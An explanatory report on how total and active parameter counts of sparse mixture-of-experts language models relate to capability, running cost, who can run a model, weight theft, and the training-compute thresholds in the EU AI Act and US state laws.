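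The gpt-oss models have three settings for reasoning effort, which change the length of the reasoning but not the parameters. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-20b scored 37.1% at low effort, 72.1% at medium and 91.7% at high. The larger gpt-oss-120b, with 5.1 billion active parameters, scored 50.4%, 80.0% and 92.5%. The smaller model at medium effort beat the larger one at low effort by more than 20 points. On GPQA Diamond, where scientific knowledge matters more, raising effort from low to high added only about 15 points to the smaller model's score, and it remained 9 points behind the larger model.

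Sparse models may gain more from long reasoning than their active parameter counts suggest. Abnar and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Alibaba's Qwen1.5 models, using one sparse model and dense models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They put ten worked solutions before each question and varied the length of those solutions, which changed how much the models wrote. Longer answers helped every model, and larger dense models gained more per additional word. The sparse model gained more per additional word than expected for a dense model with the same active parameter count. Because the test included only one sparse model, that model's training could also explain the difference.

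*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models on mathematics and science problems and estimated the FLOP each used per answer. Sparse models were generally more accurate than dense models that used similar amounts of computation. Sparse models need less computation per token, so they can generate longer reasoning with the same number of FLOP.

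However, additional reasoning eventually stopped helping, and it did so sooner on easy tests than on hard ones. Nearly all the models also used more computation on wrong answers than on right ones, probably because they wrote longest about problems they could not solve. High computation per answer therefore does not in itself indicate a capable model.

### Tasks with many actions

Agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions with tools, are harder to study in controlled experiments because small research models cannot do them well. Among released models, scores on these tasks do not consistently rise with active parameters. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Nemotron-3-Super, with 12 billion active parameters, beat both Nemotron models with 3 billion, but Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also has 3 billion active parameters, beat all three. Yang and colleagues attribute their model's weakness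 on agent tasks to its training and plan more reinforcement learning on them.

*KEEP* (2026) tested how many of a model's experts such tasks require. Its method drops some experts while the model runs, so that the model fits on a desktop computer. With half its experts dropped, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next did as well as before on SWE-bench Verified and a test of tool use. Dropping 65% lowered scores by about 2 points. With 75% dropped, the SWE-bench score fell from 79.8 to 71.2 and the tool-use score from 67.5 to 64.0. The model could thus do these tasks with far fewer experts than it stores. But the method chooses which experts to drop as the model runs, so a model that had only half as many experts from the start might not do as well.

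## Sparse designs in which both counts mislead

In a standard MoE model, the total parameter count indicates how much storage the model needs, and the active count indicates how much computation it does per token. Several newer designs make these counts less reliable by adding parameters that do almost no computation, varying the number of active parameters between tokens, or reusing the same parameters several times. Neither count shows how many bits each parameter occupies, and anyone who downloads a model can remove some of its parameters.

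### Lookup tables

Besides the usual vocabulary table, some models have an n-gram table, which stores vectors for short sequences of tokens, such as "the Milky Way". There are too many possible sequences to give each one its own row, so the model uses a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns a sequence into a row number. Unrelated sequences sometimes share a row. To limit the effect of this sharing, the model looks up each sequence in several tables with different hash functions.

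*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepSeek's version, Engram. At certain layers, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three tokens and joins the retrieved rows into one vector. It compares this vector with the token's current vector to get a number between 0 and 1, which is low if the retrieved information doesn't fit the context. It then multiplies the retrieved information by that number and adds the result to the token's vector.

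Every row of the table counts towards total parameters, but each token uses only a few rows, so the active count hardly changes. It rises slightly because the model needs extra matrices to process what it retrieves. In *Lngram* (2026), which compares Engram with a related design, these matrices add about 40 million active parameters, or less than 10%.

Cheng and colleagues trained three sparse models on the same 262 billion tokens. They made room for the smaller table by reducing the number of routed experts per layer from 72 to 55, so the first two models have identical counts:

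| | No table | 5.7B table | 18.5B table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7B | 26.7B | 39.5B |
| Active parameters | 3.8B | 3.8B | 3.8B |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

*B = billion.*

Surprisingly, the smaller table helped reasoning more than factual recall. Cheng and colleagues think this is because an ordinary model uses its early layers to recognise common phrases. In one example, a model needed six layers to identify "Diana, Princess of Wales" as one person. A table supplies such information at once, leaving more layers for other work. In support of this, the vectors at layer 5 of the model with the smaller table most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without one.

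The table also stores facts. When Cheng and colleagues switched it off in the trained model, the TriviaQA score fell to 29% of its former value, while reading comprehension scores stayed at 81% to 93% of theirs. Part of the drop may come from running the model in a way it was not trained for.

A parameter in a table affects performance differently from one in an expert. Cheng and colleagues got the lowest loss when they gave tables 20% to 25% of the parameters that are idle on each token, and large enough shares made the model worse than one without tables. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models*, found that tables help only once a model has many experts, and advise giving tables at most half of the total parameters. Their LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, is close to that limit, with 31.4 billion of its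 68.5 billion parameters in tables. *The COUNT* (2026) describes experiments with learned tables that, together with the vocabulary table, hold as many parameters as the rest of the model.

The model card for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* lists 1.6 trillion total parameters, about 48 billion active ones and 135 billion in n-gram tables. A breakdown by kernelpool in *LongCat-2.0-3bit-UVMAX*, a compressed version of the model, shows that the 1.6 trillion includes the tables. They make up about 8% of the total, so they distort it much less than in LongCat-Flash-Lite.

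Memory layers, a related design, store pairs of vectors called keys and values. They compare the token's vector with the keys and retrieve the values whose keys match best. The values retrieved therefore depend on the model's processing of the text so far, whereas the rows retrieved from an n-gram table depend only on the tokens. Like n-gram tables, memory layers add many total parameters but few active ones.

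### Active counts that are averages

Some models use more parameters on some tokens than on others. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes a Meituan model with 560 billion total parameters. Each layer has 512 ordinary experts and 256 "zero-computation" experts, which return their input unchanged. The router picks 12 of the 768 for each token, so a token can use from 0 to 12 ordinary experts. During training, a controller adjusts the router's scores to keep the average at 8.

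An ordinary expert has three matrices of 6,144 × 2,048 parameters, and the model has 28 layers. Using one more ordinary expert in every layer therefore adds 1.06 billion active parameters. With k for the average number of ordinary experts a token uses per layer, this gives:

active parameters ≈ 18.6 billion + 1.06 billion × k

The formula gives 18.6 billion for k = 0, 27 billion for k = 8 and 31.3 billion for k = 12, which are the minimum, average and maximum that Meituan publishes. A token reaches the minimum only if it uses no ordinary experts in any layer, and the maximum only if it uses 12 in every layer. For LongCat 2.0, i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* gives a range of 33 to 56 billion around the average of 48 billion.

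The average is the right figure for estimating training compute. LongCat-Flash used an average of 27 billion active parameters per token over about 20 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using the maximum active count instead would give 3.8 × 10²⁴. But the average covers all the training text, and a difficult proof may use more parameters per token than small talk. Varying the number of active parameters also improves the model. In a smaller test at equal average computation, a model that used 4.2 to 7.0 billion parameters per token reached a lower loss than one that always used 6 billion.

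Mixture-of-depths models vary the number of layers that process each token. In some layers, a router chooses which tokens to process, and the rest skip the layer. Suppose a model has 32 layers of 200 million parameters each, and half of the layers process only one token in eight. The layers hold 6.4 billion parameters, but each token uses 3.6 billion on average. The model's total and active counts therefore differ even if it has no experts.

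### Looped models

A looped model passes each token through the same layers several times. Its computation per token, ignoring attention over long texts, is about:

FLOP per token ≈ 2 × (parameters used once + r × parameters in the loop)

A looped model runs some of its layers several times for each token. One with 1 billion parameters outside the loop, 2 billion inside it and four passes does 18 billion FLOP per token, as much as a dense model with 9 billion parameters. Its developer could correctly give both its total and active counts as 3 billion, but using that figure in the standard formula for training compute would give a third of the true amount. Some looped models also let the user choose the number of passes, so their computation per token can vary.

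A loop adds computation without adding storage. Total parameters should therefore still limit how many facts a looped model can hold, but its reasoning may resemble that of a larger model.

Meituan's training of LongCat-Flash shows how arbitrary a parameter count can be. The company first trained a 14-layer version, then stacked two copies of those layers to make the 28-layer model. Until further training made the copies different, the new model did the same calculation as the 14-layer version would have done by running its layers twice. The number of parameters had roughly doubled, but the model contained no new information.

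### Bits per parameter

Developers often train models with 16 bits per parameter, and users often compress them afterwards by rounding every parameter to fewer bits. This leaves the total and active parameter counts unchanged. LongCat 2.0 has about 1.64 trillion parameters by kernelpool's breakdown, which would occupy 3.3 terabytes at 16 bits each. kernelpool's compressed version occupies about 0.73 terabytes, and pipenetwork's *LongCat-2.0-2bit*, at 2.5 bits per parameter, occupies about 0.5.

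A single bit width may not describe a compressed model either. kernelpool stores the experts and n-gram tables at 3 bits, attention at 6 and the routers at 8, choosing each width by how much error rounding causes in that part. The "3-bit" experts take about 3.5 bits per parameter, because each group of 64 parameters also stores shared numbers for converting the rounded values back.

Compression limits how much a model can remember. Morris and colleagues measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model that had used all of it would lose information when compressed to 2.5 bits per parameter. Released models store less, so they may lose less, but a parameter count alone cannot show how much they lose.

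### Removing experts and neurons after training

Total size can also change after training. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (November 2026), Zhou, Zheng and colleagues removed individual neurons from six sparse models without retraining them. A neuron here is one entry of the widened vector inside an expert, together with the parameters that produce it and pass it on.

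They ran each model on sample texts from 11 domains, such as code, medicine and law, and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. They then removed the neurons that contributed least, whichever experts they belonged to. For comparison, they tested models shrunk with REAP, an earlier method that removes whole experts.

| Model | Removed | Total parameters | Expert parameters used per token | Average ability kept |
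|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Half of the experts | 30.5B → 16.0B | 100% | 77% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Half of the neurons | 30.5B → 16.0B | 66% | 61% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | A quarter of the experts | 29.9B → 23.0B | 100% | 96% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | A quarter of the neurons | 29.9B → 23.0B | 81% | 96% |

*B = billion. Ability kept is the average of each test score divided by the original model's score.*

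Removing whole experts leaves the active count unchanged, because the router still picks eight experts of full width in each layer of Qwen3. Removing neurons makes the experts narrower. The active count then falls by less than the total, since the most-used experts keep more of their neurons. (Zhou and colleagues estimated these active figures from the original models' routing.)

In all six models, using the simpler of the two selection rules to remove a quarter of the neurons reduced average ability by 2% to 9%. Removing half reduced it by 12% to 17% in four models and by over 30% in the other two. The tests cover general knowledge, mathematics and programming, but not facts as obscure as those in Li's harder tiers, where the losses could be greater.

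Models cut to the same size can differ greatly in what they can still do. With half its neurons removed, Qwen3 solved 0.6% of the HumanEval programming problems, down from 87%. When Zhou and colleagues chose which neurons to remove using only five domains in which the model writes out its answers, a model of the same size solved 63%. The two GLM models with 23.0 billion parameters have nearly the same average score, but the one that lost neurons scored 69% on MMLU and the one that lost experts scored 62%.

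Removing a few important neurons does far more damage than removing many unimportant ones. When Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of neurons that contributed most on code, all six models scored zero on HumanEval. Removing the least important 10% changed the programming scores by less than five points. The researchers tested each model only on tasks from the domain they had targeted, so the experiment does not show that a developer could delete one dangerous skill and keep the rest. They also did not test whether retraining could restore the lost ability.

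Total size therefore describes only one version of a model, and anyone with the parameters can make a version of a different size. The chip company Cerebras has published the smaller GLM model as GLM-4.7-Flash-REAP-23B-A3B. A rule for models above 25 billion total parameters would cover the original but not this version, which keeps 96% of the original's measured ability. A developer could also raise the total without improving the model, by adding experts that the router never picks. But the large losses from removing half the neurons show that most of a model's parameters contribute to its ability.

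### What a published count should state

Developers and researchers count parameters in different ways, so a total and an active figure are comparable between models only if their publisher also states the following:

- Embeddings: whether each count includes the vocabulary table, the output matrix and any n-gram tables, and how large these are. Cheng and colleagues' dense model has 4.1 billion total parameters but 3.8 billion active ones, only because the active count leaves out the vocabulary table.
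- Shared experts: whether the active count includes them, as it should. Zhou and colleagues leave them out, along with attention, and so count 1.8 billion active parameters for Qwen3-30B-A3B instead of about 3 billion.
- Auxiliary prediction heads: whether the total includes these extra modules, which guess further tokens ahead to speed up writing. The one in GLM-4.7-Flash has 1.3 billion parameters, and users can remove it without changing the main model.
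- Average or maximum: which of the two the active count is, and on what text the developer measured it. The active counts in *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), for example, are based on the average the designers aimed for. For a looped model, the developer should also give the number of passes.
- Precision: how many bits each part of the model uses per parameter, and whether the developer trained it that way or rounded it later.

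## What each count says about who can run a model

A model's size affects risk separately from its ability, because size limits who can run the model, how fast, and in how many copies. Total size also determines how much data a thief would have to copy.

### Memory and arithmetic

The memory that a model's parameters occupy, in bytes, is:

memory = total parameters × bits per parameter / 8

An operator needs all of a model's experts available, including the idle ones. The router in each layer chooses experts only when a token arrives there, so the operator cannot know in advance which ones to load. *PagedMoE* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which uses 10 of 512 experts in each layer per token. That is 7.55 billion of its 386.55 billion routed-expert parameters, or 2%, but the next token may need any of the others.

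The arithmetic needed to run a model depends on the active count, at about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token. The table applies both rules to three models. It also shows how many chips with 80 GB of memory, such as Nvidia's H100, each model needs just to hold its parameters.

| Model | Total | Active | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 16 bits | 80 GB chips (4 bits / 16 bits) | FLOP per token |
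|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 3.6B | 10.5 GB | 42 GB | 1 / 1 | 7.2 × 10⁹ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 336 GB | 1,342 GB | 5 / 17 | 7.4 × 10¹⁰ |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8T | 104B | 1,400 GB | 5,600 GB | 18 / 70 | 2.1 × 10¹¹ |

*B = billion, T = trillion.*

Kimi K3 needs 133 times as much memory as gpt-oss-20b but does only 29 times as much arithmetic per token.

Real deployments need more memory than this, because the chips must also hold the text they are working on. K3's published file is 1.56 TB, according to the server rental company Lambda, which runs one copy on 16 Nvidia B200 chips. The file exceeds 1.4 TB partly because Moonshot AI stores attention and the shared experts at more than 4 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The *Kimi K3* guide from vLLM, a program for running models, lists eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips as the minimum. Moonshot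 AI's *Kimi K3* recommends 64 or more chips, because the model runs more efficiently on a large group of chips with fast connections.

### Processing many tokens together

A chip has to read parameters from its memory before it can calculate with them. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI, gives an H100 chip's peak rates as 3.3 trillion bytes read and 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. If the chip handles one token at a time, with one byte per parameter, reading the parameters takes about 300 times as long as the arithmetic. Operators therefore process tokens from many users together, so the chip reads each parameter once and uses it for many tokens.

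In a dense model, processing 100 tokens together cuts the reading per token to a hundredth. A sparse model gains less at first, because different tokens need different experts. Erdil's formula gives the expected share of experts that the chips must read for a batch of b tokens:

share of experts read = 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

Here s is the total number of experts divided by the number each token uses. A token skips any given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, so all b tokens skip it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b. DeepSeek-V3 uses 8 of 256 routed experts, so s is 32:

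| Tokens processed together | Share of experts read | Share read, divided by tokens | The same for a dense model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 100% |
| 32 | 64% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.96% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.10% | 0.10% |

With a batch of one token, the sparse model reads only as many weights as a dense model of its active size. With 100 tokens, it reads almost as many as a dense model of its total size, yet each expert processes only about three tokens. Keeping an H100's arithmetic units busy takes about 300 tokens per expert, or a batch of nearly 10,000. Sparse models are therefore cheap to run for a company with thousands of simultaneous users, which can fill such batches, but inefficient for a small operator, which can't fill them and still has to pay for enough memory to hold every expert.

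The formula assumes that the router assigns tokens to experts evenly and independently. Real routers use some experts more than others, so the true share is somewhat lower. The formula does not apply to shared experts, since every token uses them.

### What a sparse model costs to run

The cost of a token depends on whether the model is reading or writing it. A model can read all the tokens of a prompt at once, so arithmetic accounts for most of the cost, and the active parameter count is a good guide to it. A model writes its answer one token at a time. To generate answers quickly, a provider must use smaller batches and spread the model over more chips, which then spend most of their time reading memory and passing data to each other.

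Epoch AI gives a rule of thumb for the cost of generating fast answers to short prompts. A sparse model that uses one in eight of its experts costs about as much to run as a dense model with half as many total parameters. If the sparse model uses one in four, the comparable dense model has 65% as many.

Epoch AI based the estimate on the reported design of GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion total and 275 billion active parameters. GPT-4 would read as much memory as a dense model of 1.8 trillion parameters, have about as many layers as one of 400 billion, and pass as much data between chips as one of 635 billion. Epoch AI gave memory half the weight and the other two a quarter each:

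(1,800 billion)^0.5 × (400 billion)^0.25 × (635 billion)^0.25 ≈ 950 billion

When reading prompts, the same model would cost about as much to run as a dense one with 275 billion parameters. The rule's weights are a judgement, and recent models use far fewer than one in eight of their experts, so the rule is only a rough guide for them.

Erdil's more detailed calculation includes DeepSeek-V3. It assumes 8-bit parameters, H100 chips at $2 an hour each, and a small helper model that drafts tokens to speed up the model's output. The last four columns show a compromise between speed and price for customers who value speed highly.

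| Model | Top speed (tokens per second) | Chosen speed | Chips | Answers written at once | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (dense) | 189 | 107 | 7 | 136 | $0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (dense) | 122 | 61 | 8 | 58 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (37B active, 671B total) | 215 | 116 | 54 | 247 | $1.10 |

DeepSeek-V3 has about half as many active parameters as Llama 3 70B but costs four times as much per token at a similar speed. It has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but costs slightly less and generates text almost twice as fast. Neither count alone would have predicted its cost. It also needs many more chips than either dense model to reach that cost, which again favours large operators.

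### Running capable models at home

Total size is the main obstacle for people who want to run a model on their own hardware, but small models are now quite capable. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its list includes two sparse models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, while OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 52. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small open models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be longer. Small models have improved since then. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 came within a point of much larger models on an index of this kind. It has 27 billion parameters and would take up about 14 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

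For a model that fits in memory, speed depends more on active parameters than on total ones. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the sparse OLMoE, which has 6.9 billion total and 1.3 billion active parameters, with small dense models. On a laptop, OLMoE generated text 10% more slowly than the dense Llama 3.2 1B and used more than four times as much memory. On a small circuit board with 8 GB of memory, it was 31% slower and used 2.1 times as much energy per token. They conclude that the resources needed to run a model on such devices depend on its total parameters. Their speed measurements only partly support this, because OLMoE was faster on both devices than a dense model with 2 billion parameters. They also tested only one sparse model, which was small.

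Users can also run a sparse model that is too large for their memory by keeping the experts on a solid-state drive (SSD) and loading the ones each token needs. A dense model would have to load all its parameters for every token. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Haorui Li (2026) ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which has 748.5 billion parameters, on a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory. Li compressed the model to about 360 GB, mostly at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and kept only 8 GB of it permanently in memory. Each token uses 240 of the 15,360 routed experts.

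The laptop generated 0.21 to 0.72 tokens per second. gpt-oss-20b averages 20,000 tokens of reasoning on a competition problem, which would take 8 to 26 hours at that rate. A prompt of 3,764 tokens took more than five minutes to process, because a batch that large uses nearly every expert. Haorui Li did not measure how much the compression reduced the model's ability.

Hobbyists have reported similar results:

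- Willison (2026) describes Kimi K2.5, with a trillion parameters, running on a laptop with 96 GB of memory, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B running on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second.
- Tom's Hardware reported a home computer that ran Kimi K2.5 at about 4 tokens per second, using a 12 GB graphics card and 768 GB of Optane, a type of memory that Intel no longer makes.
- *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes a sparse model that keeps its experts in the computer's main memory and copies them to an old graphics card.

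A very large total size therefore makes private use of a sparse model slow, but does not strictly prevent it. A user might accept the wait for one carefully worked answer, but probably not for an agent that attempts hundreds of steps.

### Renting the hardware

Renting servers removes much of this limit, so total size mainly affects the price. Vast.ai, which rents out computers by use, offers a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips for running *Kimi K3*. The 16 H100 chips needed to hold DeepSeek-V3 comfortably at 8 bits would cost $32 an hour at the $2 per chip that Erdil assumes. A private person can afford that for an evening, though setting up a model across several servers takes some skill.

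Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models of any size had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In 2025, it had estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a gaming card. The difference suggests that needing a server delays private access to a given level of ability by months, not years, though the comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different years and use different measures. A company that rents out servers can also identify the customer and end the service, which is impossible when the model runs on a laptop.

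### How many copies a budget can run

One stored copy of a model can work on many conversations at once, and each of them can be a separate agent. The number of these working copies matters for risks such as mass fraud or large-scale hacking. The chips' arithmetic sets an upper limit:

maximum working copies = FLOP per second / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second for each copy)

At 70% of their peak 8-bit speed, the most that Erdil expects in practice, 1,000 H100s could run at most about 163,000 copies of DeepSeek-V3, with each copy writing 116 tokens per second. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 times as many active parameters, the limit is about 58,000. Total parameters do not appear in the formula, so the same chips can run far more copies of a sparse model than of a dense model of the same total size.

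Operators get close to this limit only if they accept slow answers. In Erdil's compromise between speed and price, 54 chips generate 247 answers at once, so 1,000 chips would run about 4,600 copies of DeepSeek-V3, less than 3% of the limit. An operator whose agents have no deadline could use larger batches and run many more copies.

A small operator stays much further from its chips' computing limit. On 16 B200s, Lambda ran 32 conversations with Kimi K3 at 9.3 tokens per second each. Including the prompts, the system processed about 1,490 tokens per second, which takes 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A single H100, an older chip, has a peak speed more than six times that, so Lambda needed the 16 B200s mainly for their memory.

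The memory needed for long conversations also limits who can run a model, and neither parameter count measures it. For every token of a conversation, the model stores data that attention will use later. By Erdil's figures, this takes about 60 KB per token in DeepSeek-V3, or 6 GB for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The dense Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, needs 36 GB for a conversation of the same length.

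### File size and theft

A thief who wants a closed model has to copy all of its experts, so the size of the file depends on total parameters and precision. The active count makes no difference. Nobody needs to steal the three models below, which are open-weight, but they show how long files of different sizes take to copy:

| Model | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabyte per second |
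|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b at 4 bits | 10.5 GB | 84 seconds | 3 hours |
| DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits | 336 GB | 45 minutes | 4 days |
| Kimi K3 as published | 1.56 TB | 3.5 hours | 18 days |

Even Kimi K3's size is little protection against theft over a fast connection that nobody monitors. An insider could also carry the model out on a single 2 TB drive. Size is more of an obstacle if the thief has to copy the file slowly to avoid notice, because the developer then has days or weeks to detect the transfer.

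Developers can increase this advantage by limiting how much data leaves their servers, because a language model's legitimate output is small. Lambda's deployment of Kimi K3 generates 298 tokens per second, or roughly 1.2 KB of text. If the servers could send out no more than that, copying the model's parameters would take about 41 years. But a developer with 1,000 such deployments has to let out 1,000 times as much data, and a thief who could use all of that capacity would need only 15 days. Compressing the parameters first would shorten the time further but make the copy somewhat less capable. The thief would still need enough hardware to run the model.

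## Training compute as a legal threshold for sparse models

Laws aimed at the most capable AI models mostly identify them by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Training compute depends on active rather than total parameters, so a sparse model can stay below a threshold that a dense model with fewer total parameters exceeds. DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion total parameters, is well below the European Union's threshold for the most capable models, while the dense Llama 3.1 405B is well above it.

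### Parameter counts in law

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) uses parameter counts in two places to classify models. Recital 98, part of the explanatory text before the articles, includes among general-purpose models those with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, such as predicting the next token. Annex XIII lists what the European Commission must consider when it decides whether a model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The list begins with the number of parameters, the training data and the training compute, and later criteria include test results, access to tools and the number of users.

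Neither passage specifies whether it means total or active parameters. Ling-mini-beta, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, would meet the description in Recital 98 only if total parameters are counted. The ambiguity matters less in Annex XIII, where the parameter count is one criterion among several and the Commission can look at both figures.

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 similarly defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one with at least tens of billions of parameters, without specifying total or active parameters. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion total parameters but only 3 billion active ones, so whether it met this criterion would have depended on which count was used. The order's interim reporting requirement used training compute instead, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models. President Trump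 revoked the order in January 2025.

### Compute thresholds

| Law | Threshold | What it means for a model above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Commission guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | Probably a general-purpose model, with duties on documentation and copyright |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumed to pose systemic risk, with duties on testing, incident reports and security |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | A frontier model, with duties on transparency and incident reports |
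| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | A frontier model, with duties similar to California's |

"Systemic risk" is the AI Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable general-purpose models could cause. The 10²³ threshold, which applies to models that generate language, or images or video from text, is only indicative. A model above it can still fall outside the rules if it does only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

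California's law has applied since January 2026. Its threshold includes the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that bring it closer to California's law. The RAISE Act's main duties begin in January 2027. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

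By the formula for training compute, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens reaches the 10²³ FLOP threshold at about 1.1 billion active parameters, 10²⁵ at 111 billion and 10²⁶ at 1.1 trillion, regardless of its total parameters. At Kimi K3's activation ratio of 3.7%, a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters would have about 30 trillion in total.

### The Commission's formula and its limits

Developers calculate the compute themselves, and in the EU they can follow the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. An annex describes two ways to estimate training compute, one from the model's architecture and one from the hardware.

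The general architecture method multiplies the number of training passes by the number of operations in one pass, where a pass includes both the forward and the backward calculation. The annex then gives a shortcut:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The European Commission offers this formula only for "some dense" language models, in which total and active parameters are the same. For an MoE model, the developer has to use the general method and count the operations of the experts that run, so the result depends on active parameters. A developer who applied the formula to an MoE model would overstate the compute by the ratio of total to active parameters. None of the annex's eight worked examples is described as an MoE model, so readers have to work out for themselves how the general method applies to one.

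A footnote limits the shortcut further, to dense models large enough that the extra computation for attention is negligible. It defines a model as large if its parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in its input. This appears to be a mistake. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the formula, stated the condition in terms of the width of the model's vectors. In a standard dense transformer, the extra computation as a share of 6 × P × D is about:

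text length / (12 × width)

Every language model in use would pass the footnote's test, including those for which the shortcut is badly wrong. For example, a dense model with Mixtral's dimensions but only one feed-forward network per layer has about 7.2 billion parameters. For training texts of 32,768 tokens, the footnote requires far more than 2,731 parameters, so the model passes easily, even though attention would add about 60% to its training compute.

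The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. It doesn't require a parameter count, but the result depends heavily on the assumed share. In one of the annex's examples, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 hours to train on Nvidia H100 chips. The Commission assumes that the chips achieved half their peak speed and calculates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A model of that size would need about 108 trillion training tokens to reach this figure by the shortcut, three times as many as in any other example in the annex. Either the chips achieved much less than half their peak speed, or the reported hours include work that the shortcut leaves out.

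Developers may use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model could therefore report 9.5 × 10²⁴ in good faith and remain below the EU threshold. Using the wrong parameter count causes a much larger error than this margin allows.

### DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B

The table applies the formula to three sparse models and one dense model, first with active parameters and then with total parameters. The second calculation is incorrect for the sparse models. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

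| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP from active count | FLOP from total count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04T | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.7 × 10²⁵ |
| LongCat-Flash | 560B | 27B (average) | 20T | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 × 10²⁵ |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405B | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

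*B = billion, T = trillion.*

Each of the three sparse models used about a third of the compute at which the EU presumption begins. If compute were calculated from total rather than active parameters, all three would appear to be far above that threshold. Llama is above it on either calculation, although it has fewer total parameters than any of the others. It used more than 11 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3.

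DeepSeek-V3's chip-hours confirm that its training compute should be calculated from active parameters rather than total parameters. DeepSeek reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic. At the active-parameter estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 17% of its 8-bit peak. The total-parameter estimate of 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP would require an average of three times the peak, which is impossible. A regulator can use the same check on any model whose developer discloses its chip-hours.

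Larger sparse models can reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so its pretraining would cross the threshold at about 16.0 trillion tokens, slightly more than Moonshot AI used for K2. A model with DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active parameters would need 45 trillion tokens.

The same count affects companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would be 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the threshold for systemic risk, if compute were calculated from total parameters. Removing experts or neurons from a finished model takes almost no training compute, so it would not make a company a provider by either count.

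### What goes into the total

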